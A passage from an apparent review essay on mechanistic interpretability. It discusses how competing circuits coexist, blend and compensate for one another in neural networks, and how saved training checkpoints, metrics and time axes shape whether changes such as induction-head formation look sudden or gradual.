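| Fewer than 5 | Stable, but the network applied the hierarchical rule only to structures it had seen |
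| 5 to 20 | Accuracy swung up and down |
| 50 or more | The network reliably settled on the hierarchical rule |

The same three regimes appeared when 99% of the copied statements favoured the linear rule and the researchers varied the structures in the other 1%, but here greater variety led to the linear rule. Variety therefore makes a network more likely to learn a general rule, and the kind of sentence determines which rule it learns.

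The swings resemble the relapses that psychologists see in children, but we can't tell what caused them from the network's answers alone. The network might rebuild a rule each time it returns to it. The pruning results of Ahuja and colleagues make it more likely that both rules were present and that small changes in their balance altered many answers at once, as in the invented network that compared two numbers. Testing this would require pruning at successive checkpoints of an unstable run. These experiments also used an artificial language of 72 words, and Qin and colleagues warn that the findings may not carry over to larger models.

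### Does the shortcut survive?

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, analyse what happens to a shortcut once a network can also learn the correct rule. Their theory is general, but their experiments use images of coloured digits, which the network must classify by whether the digit is below 5. Colour gives the right answer in 90% of the images, while the digit's shape always does.

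**The theory.** Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies spread through a population when successful ones become more common. Li and colleagues treat each training image as a player that pushes the network towards either the colour subnetwork or the digit subnetwork. Its payoff is the fall in its own loss after an update. Let *w*₁ be the amount of training the digit subnetwork has had, *w*₂ the amount the colour subnetwork has had, and γ the strength of the interaction between the two strategies. When the update matches an image's strategy, the payoffs are:

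Digit image: 1 + γ*w*₂ − *w*₁

Colour image: 1 − *w*₂ − γ*w*₁

When the update favours the other subnetwork, the payoff is multiplied by −γ for a digit image and by γ for a colour image. The table uses invented values, *w*₁ = 0.1, *w*₂ = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, for a network that has learned mostly colour so far.

| | Update favours the digit subnetwork | Update favours the colour subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
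| Image pushes towards digit | 1.10 | −0.55 |
| Image pushes towards colour | 0.28 | 0.55 |

The images would gain most if they all pushed towards the digit, but pushing towards colour is safer. If half push each way, those pushing towards the digit gain 0.28 on average and those pushing towards colour gain 0.41, so the colour strategy spreads. The digit strategy has the advantage only when more than about 57% of the images already follow it.

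When every update uses the whole training set, a few images that switch to the digit strategy gain nothing, and the theory predicts that the colour strategy wins in the long run. With small random batches, several digit images can land in one batch by chance. That batch then favours the digit subnetwork, so its digit images receive the high payoff and their strategy spreads. Li and colleagues prove that the digit strategy wins under their assumptions if the training set is large enough.

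These proofs assume that separate colour and digit subnetworks already exist early in training and that connections between them matter little in the long run. The heuristic core violates both conditions, because the parts that generalise depend on the shallow ones. The theory may therefore apply better to the coloured digits than to grammar. The researchers also warn that a shortcut may be hard to unlearn once a network has learned it too thoroughly, which the proof about small batches does not capture.

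In the coloured-digit experiments, the network learned colour quickly and later came to rely mainly on the digit. Smaller batches reduced its reliance on colour, and adding random noise to the images increased it. Both results agree with the theory. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 98.06% with batches of 128 and 97.10% when each batch was the whole training set. This comparison is weak evidence about the shortcut, because colour usually gives the right answer on those images too.

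To look for the two subnetworks, Li and colleagues froze a trained network and retrained only its final layer, once to identify the digit class and once to identify the colour. A penalty on the weights encouraged each new layer to use few neurons. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, the digit layer used three and the colour layer used one. The trained network therefore still contained information about colour, but this does not show that the network still used it with its original final layer. Switching off the colour neuron and testing images whose colour is misleading would show whether it did. The paper does describe the network forgetting its shortcut, but only in a simulation of the paper's equations.

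Language models, too, may keep using a shortcut after they learn a better rule, as the lingering preference for common names in the comparison task suggested. The question task gives the clearest evidence of what removes a shortcut. When Ahuja and colleagues added training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, the coexisting subnetworks for other rules disappeared, which also makes it less likely that pruning had created those subnetworks. The linear rule lasted while it gave the right answer on every training question, much as children keep counting from one while that works, and disappeared once the new examples contradicted it.

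## Blending mechanisms versus choosing between them

Ahuja and colleagues found subnetworks for two rules for forming questions inside one network. A child alternates between strategies, so whether such subnetworks are comparable to a child's strategies depends on how the network combines them.

### Three arrangements

Suppose three networks each contain the leading-digit and whole-value circuits from the invented example. The correct answer is "right" for both (9, 12) and (8, 15). On either pair, the leading-digit circuit alone gives "right" a probability of 10%, and the whole-value circuit alone gives it 90%. The first network blends the circuits by adding their logits. The second chooses by input, using the whole-value circuit on (9, 12) and the leading-digit circuit on (8, 15). The third picks a circuit at random on every run. The table shows the probability of "right".

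| Arrangement | 9 and 12, run 1 | 9 and 12, run 2 | 8 and 15, run 1 | 8 and 15, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Choice by input | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Random choice between trials | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |

Every row averages 50%, so the average score can't separate the three. Running the same pair twice reveals random choice, and comparing pairs reveals choice by input. Ablation also separates blending from choice by input. Without the leading-digit circuit, the blending network gives "right" 90% on both pairs. The network that chooses by input does the same on 9 and 12, but on 8 and 15 it has no working circuit left and falls to 50%.

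A blend can also produce an answer that neither circuit scores highest. If one circuit gives three possible answers scores of 3, 2 and 0, and another gives them 0, 2 and 3, the totals are 3, 4 and 3, so the network gives the second answer. A child who picked one of two such strategies on each trial would never give that answer.

A standard network cannot choose at random between mechanisms within a single pass. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, treat a language model as a causal system in which the input fixes every internal value. Chance enters only afterwards, if a program draws the answer at random from the final probabilities. Someone who saw only those draws would see the blending network answer "left" on about half its runs and "right" on the others, and might think it was switching strategies as a child does. The probabilities are the same on every run, which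 shows that it isn't switching. A model could come closest to the child's behavior when it writes out its working, because an early word drawn at random becomes part of the input for everything after it.

There is no sharp line between blending mechanisms and choosing one based on the input. In Llama3-8B, each partial arithmetic rule is active only for certain operands, and the contributions of the active rules add up. The gate in Gibson and colleagues' equation blends two circuits at 0.5 and almost entirely selects one at 0.99. In Siegler and Shrager's simulation, a child's choice depends on both the problem and chance.

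### A stored fact against the prompt

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave language models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can answer "Google" by copying from the prompt or "Apple" by recalling the stored fact. Across 10,000 prompts, the copied word beat the fact 96% of the time in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, and about 70% of the time in Pythia-6.9B.

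In a single pass through GPT-2, the logits of "Google" and "Apple" at the last position both rose from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 at the end, and a clear gap opened between them only after the fifth layer. This looks like a blend, but the rise of "Apple" alone is weak evidence of recall, because the logit of any company name might rise in such a sentence.

The attention heads give better evidence. Two late heads supplied about 70% of the attention output that favoured the fact over the copy. They attended to the word "Google" in the prompt and lowered its score, rather than raising the score of "Apple" as Ortu and colleagues had expected. Multiplying their attention to "Google" by five raised the fact's share of wins from 4% to 50%. Changing these two attention weights therefore shifted the balance by weakening copying, without changing recall.

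Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results but found a fault in the data. The prompts were supposed to include only facts that the model already completed correctly, but GPT-2 did so on just 5,179 of the 10,000. In nearly half the cases, then, copying was not up against a stored fact that would otherwise have won, and the 96% probably overstates its strength. Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts again before repeating the experiments. They also found that:

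- the copied word's logit dropped markedly when they turned the second sentence into a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", so that it no longer repeated the first;
- in Llama 3.1 8B, one head contributed heavily to copying, but support for the fact was spread over many heads;
- changing the heads that Ortu and colleagues had identified did little on topics that were rare in the original prompts.

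The balance between copying and recall therefore depends on the wording and the topic, so the input influences the choice between them, but by degree.

A child's choice between remembering and counting depends on her confidence in the remembered answer. Language models seem less sensitive to confidence. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested prompts that contained a single source and nothing to call up the model's own knowledge. In four of five models, the answer followed the source 97–100% of the time when the model's certainty was low and 94–99% when it was high. The paper also cites earlier work in which an irrelevant passage before a question made models disregard an answer they knew in over 60% of cases. Such a passage contains no rival answer, so recall can lose influence even when nothing competes with it.

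Researchers can shift a model towards copying or towards recall. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) added steering vectors (fixed patterns of activation) at selected layers of three kinds of model. They could make the models copy by intervening at various places in the input. Restoring recall was more fragile and depended on changing the activations at the answer word in the context.

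*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner example of the input determining which mechanism a network uses. Small transformers were trained on a task with two cues, one requiring them to copy a token from the prompt and the other requiring them to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six trained networks, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of parts. Networks can therefore learn to switch between circuits when the training data require it.

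Copying from a prompt can itself involve a blend of mechanisms. When a prompt pairs several people with several objects and asks who has which, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) finds that models combine three. One relies on the pairs' order in the prompt. It works well at the beginning and end of the list but poorly in the middle, where the other two give a sharper signal. The result held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

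### When other parts make up for a removed one

These studies mainly count mechanisms by ablation, which can give the wrong number. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual sentences. They expected the right answer's logit to fall by at least as much as the layer had been adding. It usually fell by less, because a later attention layer increased its own contribution, which they named the Hydra effect. MLP layers near the end, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation.

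For layers in the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit, removing it would then lower the logit by only 0.6, and a researcher who relied on that figure would underestimate the layer's contribution. This compensation happens within one pass and with the same weights, so the network has learned nothing new.

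*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads copy "Mary" to the output, and the logit for "Mary" is 2.57 higher than the logit for "John". Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablation on the intact network therefore wrongly suggests that the main heads are dispensable and the backups irrelevant.

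Gong and colleagues measured each head's effect in the intact network and again with the three main heads removed, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A backup ranked above an ordinary head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When they instead removed other trios of heads whose loss did similar damage, the backups no longer stood out. So the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads and not to damage in general.

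On this account, a mechanism can be present without being in use. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that. They argue that the supposed backups are counterweights, which push against the main mechanism all the time and relax when its signal weakens. They tested this on models judging statements true or false, where one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this core signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and they found that another part's contribution to the right verdict was roughly

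contribution = *own* + γ × λ

If, for illustration, *own* were 0.5 and γ were −1.5, the part would contribute −1.0 in the intact network and +0.5 without the core signal. From a single ablation, the part would appear to start helping only when the signal was removed, but under the formula it had been hindering before. A dormant spare would contribute nothing until the signal fell below some level and then switch on, so the line relating its contribution to the signal would bend.

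The lines were mostly straight. Of the 81 parts that the core could influence, 68 followed the formula, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two strengths in between fairly well, though this does not rule out other smooth curves. Ahmad and colleagues chose parts whose output weights already favoured or opposed words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not be typical. On the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the formula, and all seven were counterweights.

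The disagreement affects how many mechanisms we count, because a dormant backup is a second mechanism for the same answer, whereas a counterweight only suppresses the first. Recovery after ablation is evidence of a second mechanism only if the recovered answer comes from a component that can produce it. A counterweight can raise the score by suppressing the answer less, without computing it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that recovery was imperfect and noisy, which makes a single explanation for every case less likely, and both kinds of component may exist.

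Cancellation also occurs without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. A circuit's contribution at one layer may therefore never reach the output. In the OLMo 7B model, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%.

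A small drop in performance after ablation is hard to interpret because other mechanisms may have compensated for the ablated one. But a large drop, like the one Nikankin and colleagues measured in Pythia's arithmetic, shows that no other mechanism made up for the loss.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Another difficulty is that several different circuits can pass the same test. Researchers call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standard. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on a network small enough to search completely, with two hidden layers of three neurons. The network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each gave perfect answers when run alone. On average, each circuit could be read as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates. For instance,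 XOR can be written as "one or the other, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

The network has only six hidden neurons, so at most three of the 85 circuits could have no hidden neurons in common, and the rest must overlap. The count is high because the test is easy to pass, not because the network contains 85 separate solutions. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in networks with wider hidden layers, while training one network on several logic functions at once reduced it.

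Méloux and colleagues accept that these are toy networks, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger ones has to show why. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour when the right answer wins by a safe margin. For example, if six parts each add 1 to the right answer's score and a total of 3 is enough, then any three parts will do. That gives 20 sets of three, which form ten pairs with no part in common. A researcher who found one such pair could report two mechanisms when the network has a single sum with more parts than it needs.

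Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found something similar in trained language models. The questions needed two steps, such as getting from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a one-step question whose answer was the intermediate one, here France. This made the model favour the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common each had the same effect. Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the model's original margin was small, and for 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, but the pattern makes sense, because many different small changes can reverse a narrow preference.

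Makou and colleagues tested whether different-looking circuits do different things. They found 75 circuits that copy a repeated sequence in five Pythia models, using rare words in some searches and common words in others. The circuits differed between rare and common words, and even between repeated searches on the same kind of words. Yet connections found only with one kind of word also helped with the other, and a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance in all but the smallest model. The same procedure can detect distinct mechanisms, since it found two in the small networks trained on two cues.

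Other tasks give the opposite result. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) changed surface features of a task, such as how many people a sentence mentions, and found that a circuit from one version often failed on another. In some pairs, each circuit failed on the other's version, as expected if the model chooses a mechanism based on the input. The studies may differ partly because they describe circuits at different levels of detail. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole layers and heads look much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons differ from one example to the next. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that comparing interpretations requires accepting some non-uniqueness, because each one holds only at a chosen level of description.

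To say that a network "holds two solutions", a researcher therefore needs to do more than find two circuits that each reproduce the behaviour. The circuits should either give different answers on a diagnostic test set or each fail where the other works, and changing either one should alter what the intact network does. Doshi and colleagues' networks with wrong training labels come close to this standard, since removing each group of neurons damaged a different ability. The subnetworks for the two question rules give different answers, but the researchers found them by searching for parts that fit each rule, so it is less certain that the intact network uses them as units.

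## Sudden circuit or gradual reweighting: how to read saved checkpoints

Researchers who find two mechanisms in a network must still infer from saved checkpoints how the balance between them changed during training. The same run can look like a sudden switch or a slow shift depending on what they measure and how often they save. The standard example of a sudden change in language models is the formation of induction heads, the attention heads that copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

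### The bump in the loss

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, which is large if a model uses the earlier text well. In models with more than one layer, this score rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A score of 0.4 means that the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50. For large models, this window is perhaps 1–2% of training.

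Induction heads formed in the same period of training, and the loss curve, which otherwise flattened steadily, had a small bump. One-layer models, which cannot build the usual two-layer induction circuit, showed none of these changes.

The change made some predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues compared models from the start and end of the window on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book. The later models were better at completing the name "Dursleys" when it came up again, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Mrs" had come before "Dursley" earlier in the passage. These errors are diagnostic because a general improvement in language skill would not produce them.

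Two experiments give evidence beyond timing about how induction heads relate to in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues let each attention key mix information from the current token and the previous one, so a single layer could form induction heads, which normally takes two. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small models without MLPs, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

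The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their largest ones and had only 15 checkpoints for each, so two changes could easily seem to coincide. They also suggest that a network may first learn to combine layers during the window, which would allow several mechanisms to form at once. Barez and colleagues still describe induction heads as emerging abruptly, but say the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models.

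### Three parts that must all be in place

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) investigates why the change is so abrupt. The researchers trained two-layer transformers without MLPs to label handwritten characters. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network had to copy them from the context. For a long time it chose at random between the two labels in the context, which gave 50% accuracy. Then the loss dropped sharply and accuracy reached 99.99%.

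The researchers traced the drop using a method they call clamping. They fixed some of the network's activations at ideal values from the start of training and let it learn the rest.

| What the researchers supplied | What the network still had to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Flat, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
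| The whole first-layer part | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | The first-layer part and matching | A short flat stretch, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The first-layer part and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| The first-layer part and matching | Copying | Smooth |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the circuit has three interacting parts, which are the previous-token step in the first layer and the matching and copying steps in the second. Each part develops smoothly if the others already work. Adding more kinds of character slowed matching, adding more labels slowed copying, and either change delayed the drop in loss.

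A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why learning looks sudden when the parts are learned together. The three parts have strengths *a*, *b* and *c*, and the loss is ½(1 − *abc*)². When all three strengths have grown from 0 to 0.5, the loss has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.38. If *b* and *c* are instead fixed at 1, the loss has already fallen to 0.125 when *a* reaches 0.5.

A clamped run, however, shows how one part learns when the others already work. During the flat stretch of ordinary training, the parts may have grown at different rates than they do in clamped runs. The case is also not a clear example of reweighting, since the network had no earlier way of choosing the right label. The mechanisms do overlap slightly, because first-layer heads helped lower the loss directly early in training but had stopped doing so by the end.

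The finished network had several induction heads whose effects added up. The strongest reached 98% accuracy alone, and the others together reached about 98%. A network trained with only one second-layer head still learned the task, but more slowly.

### How a steady change looks sudden

Suppose the logit margin of the correct token over its only serious rival rises evenly from −4 to +4 over nine checkpoints. The last column gives the chance of getting five such tokens right in a row if the model samples each one from its probabilities.

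| Checkpoint | Logit margin | Probability of the correct token | Loss | Accuracy on one token | Chance of five correct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% | 4.02 | 0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | −3 | 4.7% | 3.05 | 0% | 0.0% |
| 3 | −2 | 11.9% | 2.13 | 0% | 0.0% |
| 4 | −1 | 26.9% | 1.31 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.69 | Tie | 3.1% |
| 6 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.31 | 100% | 20.9% |
| 7 | 2 | 88.1% | 0.13 | 100% | 53.0% |
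| 8 | 3 | 95.3% | 0.05 | 100% | 78.4% |
| 9 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.02 | 100% | 91.3% |

Accuracy, which counts the highest-scoring token as the answer, jumps from 0% to 100% around checkpoint 5. The five-token score barely moves before checkpoint 5 and then climbs steeply, while the loss has already completed 83% of its fall by then. Both the timing of the change and how sudden it looks therefore depend on the measure. The logit margin is the most useful measure for comparing mechanisms because each circuit adds to the logits directly.

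Widely spaced checkpoints exaggerate the jump. A researcher who kept only checkpoints 1, 5 and 9 would see five-token scores of 0%, 3% and 91%. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) makes the same point about curves such as *xⁿ*, which seem to leap when plotted at only a few points.

### How sudden changes look steady

Sudden changes can also look gradual when averaged over many questions. Suppose a network answers 1,000 questions, and its probability of answering each one correctly switches from almost 0% to almost 100% in a single step. If 18 questions have switched by checkpoint 1, 47 by checkpoint 2, 119 by checkpoint 3 and 500 by checkpoint 5, the average probability follows the same curve as in the table.

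The two cases differ on individual questions. At checkpoint 5, the steady network gives every correct answer a probability of 50%, while the switching network gives half of them almost 0% and the other half almost 100%. Similarly, Siegler had to separate children's trials because their average solution time hid several strategies.

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) found sudden changes of this kind in real models. They trained a 124-million-parameter language model five times and recorded its loss on a million unseen tokens at 222 checkpoints. The overall loss fell smoothly, but the loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly. These jumps were consistent across the five runs, so random training noise is unlikely to explain most of them. The models learned frequent tokens earlier and were less likely to forget them.

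A smooth average loss can therefore hide predictions that get worse as well as ones that improve. If the loss falls by 2 units on 30 of every 100 tokens, rises by 1 on 20 and stays the same on the rest, the average falls by 0.4. In Olsson and colleagues' "Mrs Potter" example, the prediction got worse because of the same new mechanism that improved other predictions.

Chang and colleagues also compared their models with simple predictors based on how often tokens and short token sequences occur. Around step 1,000, the models' predictions were closest to those based on single-token frequency, and they then came closest to those based on sequences of two, three, four and five tokens, in that order. These similarity curves peak one after another, like Siegler's waves, but a single mechanism that gradually learned to use longer contexts would also produce them, so they are weak evidence that separate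 mechanisms coexisted.

### The dispute about emergent abilities

A similar problem arises when researchers compare models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that some abilities look emergent because of the choice of metric. The margin table shows how this could happen if we read its rows as nine models of increasing size instead of nine checkpoints.

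*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that Schaeffer and colleagues found no emergence with most of the metrics in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. They also produced similar jumps in image-recognition networks. They counted a result as emergent if the gap between the best and worst scores was at least 100 times the median difference, a criterion the survey calls debatable. In the margin table, the gap in the five-token column is less than 12 times the median step between rows, so the criterion would reject a curve that many people would call a jump. The survey also argues that discontinuities remain on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation.

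*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that abilities appear when the training loss falls below a certain level, whatever the model's size, and that this threshold remains even with continuous metrics. It also criticizes Schaeffer and colleagues' use of the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. On four-option questions, a model that always gives option A 100% probability scores 1.5 on average, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Lower scores are better, but neither model has learned anything about the questions. A smoothly improving Brier score may therefore reflect better-spread guesses rather than growing ability.

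*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers stronger evidence that some jumps are real. It trains models from different random seeds and replaces exact-match accuracy with a continuous error score, the highest loss on any token in the answer. Scores across seeds still fell into two clusters, which a threshold in the metric cannot explain. Averaging such runs could produce a smooth curve even if no single run scored between the clusters.

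*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) finds that several continuous statistics, including word length and measures of how far a distribution has shifted, change sharply at about the same point in training, although the loss curve shows no such change. Because the statistics change together, the result is less likely to be an artefact of one metric, but they do not identify the mechanism responsible.

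Smooth metrics are not always the better choice. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that it also matters what a metric shows about mastery of the task. If a model gets four of the five digits in a sum right, it may be making progress, but its answer is still wrong. Partial credit is useful for studying mechanisms because a circuit can grow before it produces correct answers.

### Dividing training by the shape of the loss

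Some methods look for stages without requiring researchers to know the mechanism in advance. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use the local learning coefficient, which measures how many ways a network's weights can change without raising its loss. Take the weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly in proportion to

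ε^λ

where λ is the coefficient. If the loss is *w*₁² + *w*₂², these settings form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is *w*₁² and the other weight doesn't matter, the width of the region is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is ½. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution in this sense. In a real network, the researchers estimate it by making random changes to the weights near a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises.

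They tracked the coefficient through 50,000 steps of training a two-layer language model and placed stage boundaries where its curve briefly levelled off. The last two columns show how much of the time axis each stage occupies on a linear scale and on a logarithmic scale that starts at step 100.

| Steps | Main change | Change in coefficient | Share of ordinary axis | Share of logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
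| 0–900 | Predictions from the current token | +26.4 | 2% | 35% |
| 900–6,500 | Common short sequences | +22.5 | 11% | 32% |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads | −1.6 | 4% | 4% |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads | +8.6 | 17% | 11% |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found | +1.8 | 66% | 17% |

These stages match independent measures of what the model had learned, and other random seeds gave similar divisions. But the method alone cannot show overlap, because it gives one number for the whole network, so growth in one circuit could hide the decline of another. It also marks a boundary at any pause in the curve, even if the mechanisms on either side overlap. Other measurements in the study do show some overlap. During the second stage, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to read from and write to shared parts of the residual stream, before their attention patterns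 changed.

The researchers expect only large changes to show up as separate stages. They say the precision of the stage boundaries depends on the spacing between checkpoints.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, calculate a coefficient for each attention head on particular kinds of text, which can show where mechanisms overlap. To track what the heads had learned about simple word sequences, they used text predictions from a one-layer model, which learns little else. As previous-token heads formed, the coefficient on this data began to fall in first-layer heads that had memorised sequences, while it rose in second-layer heads. The first-layer heads then began to help predict more complex sequences, such as nested brackets.

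Ablation supports this account for one first-layer head. At step 8,500, removing the head hurt performance on one set of sequences, but by the end of training it mainly hurt bracket matching. An older mechanism can therefore lose part of its function while its components take on new functions. Wang and colleagues also found that the model's two induction heads formed several thousand steps apart, although the coefficient for the whole network showed a single induction stage.

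The theory behind these estimates assumes that a checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training, and nobody knows the true coefficients of these networks. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the estimates more than their exact values.

### Hidden states of training

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) fit a hidden Markov model to training runs. In this model, each checkpoint is in one of a few hidden states, and each state tends to produce particular measurements. They used 14 measurements of the weights, such as norms and variances, and chose the number of states with a criterion that favours simpler models.

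Researchers trained 40 networks on the modular addition task that Nanda and colleagues had studied. All 40 started in the same state and ended in the same low-loss state, but they took different routes. Runs that went directly from the first state to the second generalised fastest, and their parameter norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations between the two. Runs whose norm initially fell by more or less than this tended to take slower routes. Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 all followed the same route.

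This method assigns each checkpoint a single state, so it cannot show that a checkpoint mixes two mechanisms. If one measurement rose evenly from 0 to 8 over nine checkpoints and the method used two states centred on 2 and 6, it would put the early checkpoints in one state and the late ones in the other. It might give a long overlap its own state, but researchers would need to look inside the network to find out what that state contained. A small circuit could also grow without much effect on the norms and variances of the weights as a whole, so the method could miss it. The method is more useful for finding where separate runs diverge and which checkpoints deserve closer study.

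### Influence that peaks at transitions

Influence functions estimate how a network's loss on one example would change if another example counted more in training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, use a version that makes small random changes to a checkpoint's weights and tests whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together.

They predict that influence can peak when training passes from one solution to another. If *p* is the probability of the older solution among the nearby weight settings, the transition adds a term of this size to the shared variation in the losses:

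*p* × (1 − *p*) × (difference in loss on example 1) × (difference in loss on example 2)

Suppose the solutions differ by 2 on the first example and by 1 on the second. The term is 0.50 when the solutions are equally likely, 0.18 when one has a probability of 90%, and 0.02 when that probability is 99%. The peak is largest for the examples on which the solutions differ most, so it also helps in choosing which examples to study.

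Lee and colleagues studied a small network that learned to tell plants from animals, then mammals from birds. Extra training on "dog" helped the network learn about "sparrow" early on but hindered it later, when the network had to separate the two. Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern. In the Pythia language models, influence between repeated patterns began to change at about step 128, grew until about step 30,000 and then declined. In another small language model, giving repeated patterns more weight as the induction circuit began to form sped up its formation much more than doing so earlier.

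A peak does not show that two mechanisms are active in one network. The formula assigns probabilities to different settings of the weights, each with its own solution. A single network that runs two circuits and adds their logits counts as one solution, and a slow change in their balance need not produce a peak. The long rise in Pythia suggests that the role of these training examples changed gradually, but the rise covers many tokens and could be an average of sharper changes. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their theory, which describes an idealised statistical learner, and ordinary training.

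### Following features through pretraining

Feature tracking can detect coexistence more directly. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trains a crosscoder, a network that learns one list of features to describe the activations of several checkpoints. The crosscoder can then show which checkpoints contain each feature. In Pythia, some features appeared at only one checkpoint and others at more than one. Detectors for individual tokens gave way to detectors for broader groups, such as nouns formed from verbs, and this continued after accuracy had levelled off. By the latest checkpoint, low-level features had faded and grammatical ones had grown stronger.

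The shared features are evidence that some early components survive, and the changes after accuracy levelled off would not show in the model's answers. The timing is much less clear, because the comparisons include checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, and a feature that grew steadily between the last two would look the same as one that appeared suddenly. The method also worked less well on checkpoints that were far apart, so a feature may seem to disappear partly because it was described poorly. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, by Ge, Shu and colleagues, also examines how concepts change during pretraining.

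### Checkpoint spacing and the time axis

Many projects save checkpoints often early in training and rarely later. Chang and colleagues increased the gap between checkpoints in proportion to the step number, from 100 steps to 25,000. Under this schedule, a change lasting 5,000 steps would cover about 12 checkpoints if it began at step 10,000, and about two if it began at step 100,000. At step 500,000 it could fall entirely between two neighbouring checkpoints. A late change is therefore more likely to look sudden than an early one of the same length.

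A logarithmic step axis also affects how sudden a change looks. It gives steps 100–1,000 the same width as steps 10,000–100,000, so it stretches early changes and compresses late ones, as it does with the stages in Hoogland and colleagues' run. A quantity that grows at a constant rate per step looks flat and then steep on this axis, as if its growth had suddenly sped up.

The choice of time axis also affects methods that search for plateaus. Hoogland and colleagues measure change relative to the logarithm of time, which multiplies the rate per step by the step number. A coefficient that rises by 1 every 1,000 steps therefore has a rate of 1 at step 1,000 and 40 at step 40,000. The same slow drift could count as a plateau early in training and as movement later. Plotting the curve on both linear and logarithmic time axes would make this easier to spot.

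### Measurements that would separate the two readings

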